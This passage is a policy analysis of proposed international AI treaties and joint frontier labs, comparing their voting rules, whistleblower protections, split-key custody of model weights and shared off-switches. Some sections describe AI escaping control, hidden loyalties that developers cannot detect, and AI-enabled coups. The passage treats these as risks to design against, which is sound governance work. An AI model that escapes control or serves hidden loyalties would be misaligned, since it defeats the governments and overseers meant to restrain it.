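The EU improved its own rules after a similar failure. In 1998 Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, gave members of the European Parliament evidence of fraud and favouritism. The Commission suspended him on half pay. Independent experts later confirmed serious problems, and in March 1999 the entire Commission resigned. Since 2004, the EU's staff rules have protected officials who report serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office. If neither acts within a reasonable time, officials may report to the head of another EU institution, such as the Parliament.

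An insider who accuses an agency can be wrong. In 2019 someone leaked an OPCW engineer's assessment that disputed the organisation's findings about a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Russia and Syria used the leak to argue that the OPCW had suppressed the truth. The director-general ordered an inquiry, which concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and he denied that they were whistleblowers. In 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the chlorine used in the attack. That finding supports the OPCW's conclusion, but the director-general was a poor choice to oversee an inquiry into a leak that had embarrassed his organisation.

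An AI agency could assign complaints to an ombudsman appointed by the conference of all members and removable only by judges. The ombudsman could read confidential files and tell the conference whether a complaint had merit without publishing a model's code or an inspector's sources. Staff who suffered retaliation would also need a court. *Semi-Annual Review of ILO Administrative Tribunal Decisions* (Fauth, 2006) describes a case at the International Telecommunication Union in which a director had suffered harassment as a whistleblower. In another case, the tribunal awarded €30,000 to an employee of the nuclear test-ban organisation for workplace harassment. The ISIA could accept the same tribunal's jurisdiction with one sentence in Article III.

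## Joint projects that would build frontier AI themselves

A joint frontier project would own the most capable AI system in the world and the chips to run it, whereas an agency that only inspects and regulates doesn't need to own a powerful system. Whoever controlled the system and chips could use them for cyberattacks, weapons research or surveillance before a council had time to meet, and other governments might not be strong enough to take the system back.

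The project's rules would therefore protect its members only while the people with physical control obeyed them. If a treaty required two thirds of members to approve any military use, a host government that seized the laboratory could ignore the vote. A director could secretly run the system for a friendly government, or the company that trained it could keep a copy. Sanctions might persuade an ordinary violator to give in, but they would work badly against a country using AI to replace lost imports and break into other countries' banks.

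Supporters accept this danger because they think the alternatives are worse. Rival companies and governments have reasons to skimp on safety to finish first, and a single shared project would remove much of that pressure. The idea appeals to prominent scientists as well as campaigners. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio contributed to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues.

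### MAGIC, GUARD and the TAISC laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP on anyone else's training runs. Members would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would check one another's enforcement.

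The laboratory would be among the most secure places on Earth. It would be in a politically neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and its computers would not be connected to the internet. Researchers would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and sign secrecy agreements that they could be imprisoned for breaking.

These rules would stop many thieves, but they would also protect a corrupt director. An engineer who found that the director was running the system for one government could go to prison for telling the others, because the proposal makes no exception for whistleblowers. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. But the project kept its work hidden more reliably from the American public than from Soviet intelligence, which had informants inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

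The MAGIC proposal contains no voting rule and does not specify who would hold the model weights or who could shut the system down. Any country could join and share the benefits, but only a small group of vetted researchers would do the most advanced work, so most members would have to trust a laboratory they could not enter. *Taking control* (2023) nevertheless claims that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. That oversight would depend on voting rules and access rights that members would still have to negotiate.

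Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. If the laboratories were in different countries, no single host country could seize everything, but each extra site would give thieves another target.

*A Narrow Path* proposes GUARD, a multinational body that resembles MAGIC. The plan's executive summary allots no votes in GUARD either. But if the plan's 20-year prohibition on superintelligence binds GUARD, a government that seized its laboratory during those years would get a less dangerous system. TAISC has a clearer rule, because its upper training limit has no exception for the joint laboratory. Such a limit reduces what anyone could gain by seizing the laboratory, however its members vote.

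### A European laboratory without a monopoly

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has inspired several AI proposals. The most detailed European one is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory to help Europe catch up with American companies in general-purpose AI, without relying on a ban to stop them. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years.

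A board of member countries would keep final control of the laboratory. The first members would be EU and neighbouring states plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology. Two independent boards of experts would publicly assess whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and scaling up and releasing its systems responsibly. A critical assessment could embarrass the member governments, but the experts would have no power to overrule them.

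Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body already used to buy supercomputers. This legal form would provide the stronger outside check because the laboratory's decisions, unlike MAGIC's, could be challenged in the EU's courts.

Seizing this laboratory would also be less rewarding than seizing MAGIC, because American and Chinese companies would probably have systems of similar strength. But competition from those companies also means that the race continues. The laboratory would earn money from industry, licences and renting out its computers, so it would face some of the commercial pressure that a monopoly is supposed to remove.

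The European Commission has started a smaller initiative, RAISE, for AI in science. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations think it could become the proposed laboratory's research hub if the EU designs it well. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in the news service Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI because they do not concentrate people, money and equipment in one place.

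### One vote per state at CERN

CERN was founded in 1954. Chatham House counted 23 member states, and Estonia and Slovenia have since joined. Each member has one vote on the governing council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the members' contributions, has the same vote as Slovakia. This arrangement has lasted seven decades, which shows that large contributors will sometimes accept equal votes.

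Large contributors had little reason to refuse equal votes at CERN. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A government that seized the building would gain an expensive machine for studying particles, and other governments could already read most of what the scientists had learned with it. An AI laboratory's most valuable result would be its model weights, which it would have to keep secret. The United States would therefore give up much more by accepting equal votes at an AI laboratory than Germany does at CERN. If nine countries founded the laboratory and the United States paid half the cost, five others could outvote it on how to use a system with enormous military value.

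### How Intelsat's members voted

The satellite organisation Intelsat gave its largest investor far more influence. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill argue that Intelsat is a good model if governments build AGI together, but they do not claim that governments should.

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. It chose a shared one mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to reach developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly for rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work with foreign partners, and in 1964 the system's first members signed an interim agreement.

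Intelsat divided votes according to each member's share of the investment, which the founders set from estimates of international telephone traffic. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) assigns the United States 61% of the initial $200 million cost, and therefore 61 votes out of 100. Britain had 8.4 votes, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each.

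Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the shares in the annex add up to 100% only if it is 61%. The difference matters because countries that joined later could together hold up to 17%, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The United States would keep at least 50.6% if it started with 61%, but could lose its majority if it started with 60.1%.

The founders limited that majority on fourteen subjects, including budgets, launches and large contracts. Decisions on these needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 votes from other members. For some decisions about the first satellites, 8.5 votes from other members were enough if the members had not agreed within 60 days. The table applies these rules to a contract for one of those satellites.

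| Members in favour | Votes | First 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

If the European members all opposed a contract, they could therefore delay it for two months, but they could not stop it once Canada, Australia and Japan agreed with the United States. Nobody could award a contract over American objections. According to Forethought, the members in practice made most decisions unanimously.

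The United States also had more influence than its votes alone gave it. COMSAT, an American company, cast the American vote and managed the whole system, so it helped supervise its own work. The committee of members could give COMSAT instructions, but COMSAT's engineers wrote the technical proposals and operated the equipment. An AI project that hired a company to build its model would depend on that company in the same way.

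### From interim to permanent rules

The other founders accepted American dominance in 1964 partly because the agreement promised negotiations on a permanent arrangement by 1969. Those negotiations took until 1971, and the new rules took effect in February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) sets out those rules.

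No member could now cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the system. If a member's share was larger, the other governors split the excess equally. A major decision needed either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares. On a board of 20 governors, 17 could therefore overrule the United States and two allies, but the United States and three allies could still block a decision. A separate assembly gave every state one vote, though it mostly set general policy and approved amendments. Management had passed from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by the end of the decade.

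The United States could have blocked the new agreement, because it needed approval from members holding two thirds of the investment and the American share was still above half. It did not, which is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes keep a promise to give up control.

But the promise was easy to keep at the time. Forethought notes that everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States wanted control mainly over the early choices, such as the type of satellite. By 1973 it had made those choices. In AI the lead might grow, because a capable system could help its owner build the next one. The founder with the most votes would then have less reason each year to share them, and the others would have less power to insist.

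Intelsat also controlled much less dangerous technology than a frontier AI project would. A government that seized its satellites would have gained telephone and television links, which the United States could build for itself anyway. Nobody knows whether investment-weighted votes would restrain a member that could gain lasting military superiority by ignoring them.

### Counting votes in an Intelsat for AGI

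A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), uses the comparison to propose a design. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would need the project's permission to train any model above 10^27 FLOP. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, so companies could continue much of their present work.

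The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that obeyed the training limit would receive 10% whether or not they joined, and companies and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have none. Ordinary questions would require only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone.

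The note proposes that major decisions, such as releasing the weights or deploying a model, require the agreement of members with two thirds of the votes and of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). But the draft treaty at the end of the note includes only the first requirement. The omission could be decisive because the treaty does not specify how to count shares that carry no votes.

| Shares that count towards the total | American share of the votes | Can the United States reach two thirds alone? |
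|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | No |
| All except 23% owned by companies | 68% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 78% | Yes |

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a model for military planning, and Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands object. Under the two-test rule they can block it, because that leaves only five other founders. Under the treaty text, if companies had bought all the shares on sale, the United States could approve the model alone. It could also amend the treaty alone, since amendments need the same majority. Restoring the founders' test would fix this.

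Even the two-test rule would leave important questions to the American majority. The list of major decisions omits who guards the data centres and who has administrator access to the computers. It covers deploying a model, but officials could argue that using one inside the project to design its successor is not deployment.

Like Intelsat, the project would begin under interim rules. Members would agree permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The most dangerous period might therefore fall entirely under the interim rules, which favour the United States most. Members could instead tie the deadline to a capability level well short of AGI, when the smaller founders would still have something to bargain with.

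Forethought calls its support for such a project tentative and lists concentration of power among its main worries. Its proposal gives the United States a majority because Forethought doubts the country would join otherwise. Forethought also hopes the other founders could bargain together, since the United States depends on them for chipmaking machines and other supplies, whereas it did not depend on them for satellites.

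### Giving members the power to stop the project

States outside a joint project might see it as an attempt to dominate them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. China might see a project with an American majority as such a bid, even if eight other democracies had joined. Forethought's proposal tries to reduce this risk by offering non-members that obey the limits a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty.

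A design called *multi-sovereign deterrence* would use a similar threat to control the joint project itself. A central body would gather most of the world's frontier computing in a few monitored sites and supervise all AI development there. It could run advanced systems only for limited purposes, such as making them safer and building defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. Member states would keep their own means of halting the central body so that it could not become a tyranny.

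A minority of members could shut down the project's computers using shared remote off-switches. At an illustrative threshold of 30%, 15 of 50 members would be enough. As a last resort, any state with the weapons to do so could strike the data centres, which the central body would place far from cities to limit deaths. Members could use these powers without the central body's permission, even if a rival had captured that body. The powers also reverse the usual collective action problem, since a majority must be persuaded to keep the project running rather than to stop it.

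A low threshold also has drawbacks. Fifteen governments could threaten to shut down hospitals and factories that relied on the project's AI unless they received more computing time. A threshold above half would prevent this but would let a majority protect a project that it was abusing. Members could allow 30% to pause the training of new models but require more votes to switch off a system that people already depend on.

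The threat of a strike is also weakest once the central body has clearly turned against the members, because by then it might already have copied the weights elsewhere or used its AI to strengthen its defences. Governments would hesitate to strike earlier, since destroying the sites would deprive every member of the benefits. Smaller members have no long-range missiles, so they would depend on the switches.

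### Split keys and off-switches

Forethought proposes similar physical checks against an American takeover. The project would spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half the computing in the United States, and leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. It would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without six of the nine. The draft treaty also omits both checks.

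*Split custody* of this kind is mathematically simple. The project could encrypt the weights with one secret number, *k*, and divide that number by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It picks a random curve of the form

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

and gives each founder one point on it. Six points fix the curve exactly and reveal *k*, its value at x = 0. Five points are compatible with every possible value of *k*, so five founders acting together learn nothing. (In practice the calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which makes this exact.)

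Dividing the key this way also creates new possibilities for abuse. Any four founders could lock everyone out by refusing to use their shares. Six founders could unlock the weights without the United States, which would probably refuse to pay for half the project on those terms. The project could instead split the key in two, giving one half to the United States and dividing the other among the remaining eight founders. Unlocking the weights would then require both the United States and other founders, but the United States could still keep them locked forever.

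A bigger weakness appears when somebody runs the model, because chips cannot compute with encrypted weights except by methods far too slow for a large system. During months of training or use, an unencrypted working copy would exist in data centres on American soil, and soldiers who occupied those data centres would not need the founders' keys. Secure enclaves could protect the working copy, but American companies design most of the processors they need. Split custody therefore protects a stored backup much better than a system in daily operation.

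*Shared shutdown* covers the period when the model is running, but a switch that works by sending a signal would fail if the occupiers cut the cable. Chips that need regular approval to keep working, which the MIRI drafters suggest as a barrier to withdrawal, would be safer because the founders could stop the model by withholding approval. Even this would fail if the occupiers had already copied the weights to unrestricted chips, so the approval system would have to cover nearly all the chips able to run the model.

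The draft treaty also calls for limits on the AI's instructions, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person. These limits might make the system refuse a coup leader's first orders. But someone who held the weights could retrain it, and developers cannot yet reliably verify that a model has no hidden loyalties.

Institutions have tried some of these checks, though never on a frontier AI system shared by several governments.

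| Check | Where people have tried it | What the experience leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Votes weighted by investment | Intelsat from 1964 | Whether a dominant member obeys when it could gain military superiority |
| One vote per state | CERN from 1954 | Whether large payers accept it for secret technology |
| Split custody | Backup of the internet's root security key | Whether it works for a system in constant use |
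| Two governments' keys | American Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–1963 | Whether the host would respect it during a dispute |
| Shared shutdown of AI chips | No known case between governments | Whether it can resist a capable government |

The internet example comes from the system that checks whether web addresses lead to the right computers. Seven people from different countries each hold part of what is needed to recover the system's main key, and any five of them are enough. They are volunteers, and what they guard has little value to a thief who wants to stay unnoticed, so their reliability is weak evidence of how governments would act under pressure.

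The Thor missiles are closer to a joint AI project. Britain hosted them and its air force operated them, but an American officer held a separate key for arming the nuclear warhead. Neither government could use the weapons alone. The two countries were close allies, the arrangement lasted only about five years, and neither tried to break it. Britain could have overpowered a few American officers, but it would have lost its most important ally and gained warheads it did not need, because it was already building its own.

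Even if the hardware works and a key requires six governments to agree, legal rules are still needed to make those governments explain their reasons, to assess whether the reasons are good and to compensate a member for lost computing time. Intelsat's interim agreement called for members to arrange for an impartial tribunal to settle their legal disputes, and an AI project could do the same for disagreements over access and money. For irreversible decisions, such as copying the weights or starting a much larger training run, the hardware should enforce the same majority that the treaty requires. A member that lost the vote would then have to defeat the safeguards physically, which would take time and warn the others.

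### Whether one project should escape the ban

Scholefield and colleagues would allow no exemption for an international laboratory because they, like MIRI, think the main danger comes from the AI rather than its owner. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, international ownership does not make it safe. A model that escaped from MAGIC could kill as many people as one that escaped from a private company, and the voting rules, split keys and courts would not restrain it.

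Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, rather than race towards the most powerful system. It would try to rebuild the same abilities in a form that researchers could understand and prove safe. It would move on to stronger models only after that, and slowly. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. A private company that paused for ten years would go bankrupt or fall behind, but MAGIC could wait that long because it would have a monopoly.

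This reply is persuasive if AI is dangerous mainly because of haste, but weaker if the problem is that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs. The research they propose could also be dangerous, since a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model would make a large model much stronger. They would therefore vet results before sharing them, even with member countries.

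A monopoly would still face some pressure to continue, because members would be waiting for medicines and economic growth, and the scientists would have spent their careers on the work. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would decide that a model was safe. If the laboratory's own director decided, the exemption would depend on someone with strong reasons to say yes. An outside panel with no stake in the project could instead decide whether to approve each larger run, and treat any doubt as a reason to refuse.

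Forethought proposes a riskier project, which would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt and would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this could bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over the final steps. At the pace Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold larger run equals about two years of algorithmic progress. The project could use that lead to pause for safety work while its rivals caught up. But it would also reach dangerous systems up to two years earlier, and if its members then refused to pause, everyone would have less time to prepare.

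The disagreement is partly about what governments can enforce. A complete ban would leave no superintelligence to steal, but it offers countries less in return for giving up their own projects than a joint laboratory, which can promise them a share in its discoveries. The laboratory could win much of their support with narrow systems for medicine or materials, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to be MAGIC's first products. A treaty could at first authorise only these narrow systems and require a new agreement, ratified by the members' parliaments, before the laboratory built anything more general.

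## Whether the drafts neglect abuse by the governing body

Many of the people who wrote these drafts fear human extinction, which may have shaped what they guarded against. A critic could say they planned carefully for governments that cheat but assumed the agency itself would behave well. Checking which safeguards each draft contains and where its writers found them would test this criticism.

### The safeguards compared

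*Present* means a draft contains the item in usable form, and *partial* means it covers only some of the problem. *Absent* means it lacks the item entirely. *Deferred* means it leaves the matter to an annex, a later agreement or national law. A dash means no rating, usually because the draft is an outline, which can omit a subject without rejecting it. TAISC has no row because every cell would be a dash.

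The first column includes commentary as well as treaty articles, because a warning in either shows awareness of the danger. In the last three columns, *partial* means a passing mention.

| Draft | Names abuse by the agency | Time limit on emergency powers | Outside review | Staff independence | Expiry date | Cites nuclear or chemical treaties | Cites WTO | Cites EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
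| September 2025 MIRI draft | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial | Partial |
| November 2025 MIRI draft | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial | Partial |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | – | Deferred | Partial | Deferred | Absent | Present | – | – |
| IAIO plan | Present | – | – | – | – | Present | Present | – |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Partial | Deferred | Partial | Deferred | Deferred | – | – | – |
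| *A Narrow Path* | – | – | Deferred | Partial | Partial | – | – | – |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | – | – | – | Deferred | Absent | – | – | Present |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Both MIRI drafts get a *partial* for emergency powers because their thirty-day limit covers changes to the thresholds but not pauses or shutdown orders. The 2023 treaty gets a *partial* for outside review because two governments could take a dispute to a court if both agreed. *A Narrow Path* proposes independent regulators, but only at the national level, and nothing would end automatically at its 20-year horizon.

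No draft is rated *present* for any of the four safeguards in the middle columns. The ratings in the expiry column are the weakest evidence of neglect, because a fixed end date could restart the race, which is a reason to leave one out.

### What the drafters borrowed

The September notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies discuss precedents for fourteen articles. For thirteen of them, the notes cite an arms-control agreement or a weapons inspection body. The exception is Article VIII, on banned research, where the notes rely mostly on American secrecy law. The WTO appears only in a footnote about how it replaced an earlier trade agreement. The EU appears as a party to the Iran nuclear deal and as the source of a rule protecting whistleblowers.

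The ISIA would have powers closer to the EU's than to the IAEA's, but its legal checks would be weaker than the IAEA's. Arms control is a natural model for a ban, but arms control institutions have little power over companies. The IAEA cannot close a reactor or decide what physicists may study, so its founders had less need to provide for appeals. The EU can fine companies and overrule governments, and its members gave it courts along with those powers.

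The choice of models explains only part of the gap, because the drafters also left out safeguards that their models contain. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the OPCW's staff to take instructions from any government. The drafters copied the OPCW's three-part structure but left out this rule and the Convention's route to the International Court of Justice.

The drafters' American precedents have a similar problem, because they come from a legal system that protects owners. To show that constant monitoring of private sites is normal, the drafters cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. But the plant's owner can challenge the commission's orders in federal court. The drafters also suggest that the American government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, which requires fair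 compensation. An owner in a country without that rule might get nothing, since the treaty does not require governments to pay.

For banned research, the drafters cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. They acknowledge that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An AI agency that applied the same doctrine worldwide would have even less legal supervision.

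Trager and colleagues modeled the IAIO mainly on bodies in civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, which, like the IAIO, deal with governments rather than companies. Such an agency has less power to abuse, which may be why the IAIO plan mentions the risk of abuse without a long list of safeguards against it.

### Evidence for the accusation

The MIRI drafters are much more suspicious of governments than of the ISIA. In their notes on locating chips, they write that most governments "would not and should not blindly trust other parties" and would need to verify compliance. They treat distrust of the ISIA mainly as a reason governments might refuse to join.

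The November paper by Scher and colleagues has a similar emphasis. It answers ten objections to the plan, one of which concerns authoritarianism. Its examples of who could defeat the agreement are countries that never joined and members running secret projects. They do not include an agency that loses its members' trust by abusing its powers.

The articles are also aimed at governments. Article XI of both drafts expressly lets a state complain that another has misused Protective Actions, but it doesn't mention the agency's misuse of inspections or pause orders. One clause in Article X does cover the agency's conduct. It makes revealing a whistleblower's identity without authorisation a violation of the treaty, and the agency shares the duty to protect that identity. But the listed penalties, such as sanctions and the surrender of AI hardware, would make no sense against an international official.

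### Evidence against it

The drafters considered the risk of abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They name centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers as features that governments could misuse.

The November draft also reduces some of the agency's powers over individuals. The September draft lets the ISIA monitor the employment and "whereabouts" of people who have worked on restricted research. The November draft still lets it monitor their employment, but not their whereabouts. It also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers.

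That second change could make violations harder to detect. If China were hiding an illegal project, a Chinese official sitting in on the interview could frighten the researcher into silence. The drafters accepted this risk to protect people from the interviewers, which shows that they were not thinking only about cheating.

The drafters also softened their example of how governments might punish illegal research. In September they suggested the Atomic Energy Act as a possible template and noted that it allowed the death penalty for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. In November they described the act's penalties as fines and imprisonment, with more severe punishment sometimes for treason. A footnote in both versions suggests that governments might treat a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such a law would be dangerous under a government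 that wanted to imprison its critics, especially since the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is pursuing superintelligence.

The November revision therefore protects researchers better, but it protects most member states less because it also removed the conference of all members and thirteen of the fifteen council seats. The drafters saw the danger and discussed it in their commentary, so "neglect" is too strong a word, but they turned little of that discussion into rules that bind the agency.

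### Whether the alternative is worse

Scher and colleagues defend their plan mainly by comparing it with a world in which a few people might control the first superintelligence.

That comparison fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument. A superintelligence can make its owners dictators only if it obeys them, and the authors do not expect developers to learn how to ensure that in time. Suppose developers had a one-in-ten chance of controlling the first superintelligence, and half of those cases led to a lasting dictatorship. The risk of dictatorship without an agreement would then be 5%. In most of the other cases, the authors would expect people to lose control of the AI and perhaps die. That is a strong reason to want a ban, but it means the comparison about authoritarianism favours the agreement less than it first appears to.

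The length of the ban also matters, since the proposed halt could last decades. If the agency had a 0.5% chance each year of falling under authoritarian control, the total risk would pass 5% in the eleventh year and reach about 9.5% after twenty. The 0.5% is an invented figure, and the proposal gives no estimate of its own. A safeguard that looks unnecessary in the first year could therefore be valuable later. The agreement would also leave existing AI systems in use, so a government could keep using them to watch its citizens.

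Even if the agreement is safer than no agreement, one with better safeguards might be safer still, so comparing it with no agreement cannot justify the absent ratings in the table.

### Critics of a global AI authority

The investor Peter Thiel has made one of the best-known attacks on the idea of such a body. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he warned that people who fear AI would demand a world government that controlled all computers and logged every keystroke. Thiel has invested in AI companies and benefits if governments leave them alone, though this doesn't show that his warning is wrong.

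The MIRI drafts leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, so they are far from logging keystrokes. But Scher and colleagues describe a real pressure to go further. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a single H100 could do what 16 do today after about two and a half years. After five years, a fifteenth of an H100 would be enough, which is less than a good gaming computer provides.

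The authors call monitoring consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable" and doubt that it is even possible. They want to avoid it by banning research that makes training more efficient. How far the agency monitored people's home computers would therefore depend on whether the research bans worked. If they failed, the agency could repeatedly lower the limit on unmonitored chips, and neither draft sets a minimum.

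Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also distrusts central control of AI, but he has proposed a way to limit it. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested that large AI chips should stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. Each permit would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies could not shut down an Indian data centre while leaving an American one running.

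This design would prevent one kind of selective enforcement better than any voting rule in the drafts. But it could not stop one violator without stopping everyone else, and any of the three bodies could demand concessions by threatening to withhold its signature. It would suit a worldwide emergency, but routine enforcement would still need an agency that can single out violators.

Other critics worry less about international officials than about whoever controls advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A leader with advanced AI might not need them, especially if the systems were loyal to that leader and nobody else had comparable ones.

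This argument mostly favours a ban over a joint laboratory, since an agency without powerful AI still depends on human staff who can resign or report it. But the exemptions in the MIRI drafts are a weak point, because they could let one project train a system that no other country was allowed to match. None of the safeguards in the table would reveal whether that system had a hidden loyalty.

### Whether the drafts are too early to judge

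Defenders of the drafts can fairly reply that the outlines and the 2023 compute-cap treaty are sketches, and that nobody should criticise them for missing clauses.

This argument is less convincing for the MIRI drafts, because they mark where details are to be added later. The September text refers to an annex in eight places. One concerns the division of council seats among regions, and the other seven concern subjects such as the definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring factories. None covers an appeal procedure or rules on staff independence. Lawyers turning the draft into a treaty would probably add a ban on outside instructions, since such bans are routine. They would be less likely to add a court unless a government demanded one.

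### Whether vetoes are enough

A second reply is that the governments in charge already restrain the agency. This depends on the draft. The council in the September draft has no vetoes, but in the November draft either founder can stop almost any decision by the CTB.

That veto addresses an objection from American officials. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. An American government with a veto would have much less to fear from such a body, but the governments of Brazil or South Korea would have as much to fear as before, and perhaps more, because the veto could also protect an official who favoured American companies.

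A veto also works only when its holder knows about a decision. If a CTB employee sold a company's training code, there would be no proposal for anyone to veto. Rules on staff independence and outside review cover conduct that never reaches the council, so vetoes cannot replace those rules.

### Whether a weak agency is the greater danger

The most serious defence of the drafts is that safeguards could make the agency too slow or timid to prevent a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. If a court's delays raised that chance by one percentage point, they would add about 80 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive today, a greater harm than almost any kind of official abuse could cause.

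But this argument applies only to safeguards that slow the agency down. A court would not delay the agency by reviewing a pause order that stays in force during the review, and neither would a ban on staff taking instructions from governments. The fear of delay could therefore explain why the drafters avoided a court with power to suspend orders, but not why they left out rules on staff.

Safeguards can also make an agency stronger. The September drafters expect the ISIA's work to build trust between its members over time, and they rely on governments to give it intelligence about one another. Governments would share less with an agency whose staff might be working for a rival. As the UN inspectors in Iraq found, if one government misuses an inspection body, the inspected state can use that as an excuse to shut the inspectors out.

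In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier warn that advanced AI could make a state too strong for its citizens to control or too weak to govern. An AI agency could likewise be too strong to control or too weak to do its job, and designers who consider only the second risk will tend to keep adding powers.

### Independent regulators in China

*A Narrow Path* shows how hard it can be to guard against both failures at once. It relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of politics and able to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. Such independence is unrealistic in China, where the Communist Party has authority over every ministry and regulator. The plan's *partial* rating for staff independence would therefore mean little in one of the two countries that matter most.

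Local governments could also be an obstacle. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors. This changed only after the central government sent its own inspectors. A province that had attracted a leading AI company might protect it similarly, for example by delaying inspections or softening safety reports.

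The Chinese government could reduce local cheating by giving central officials and party committees inside companies more control over AI. That might improve compliance with the treaty, but it would also give the ruling party more power over the technology and the people who build it. International inspectors who reported only that training runs were below the limit could certify China as fully compliant while this happened.

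The treaty could instead require national regulators to be technically competent and open to inspection, and require only the agency's own staff to be independent. A Chinese regulator could realistically meet those terms, since China's nuclear regulators are competent and work alongside IAEA inspectors even though they are not independent of the party. The missing staff rules in the MIRI drafts would then matter more, because in some countries the international inspectors would be the only officials whom the government did not control.
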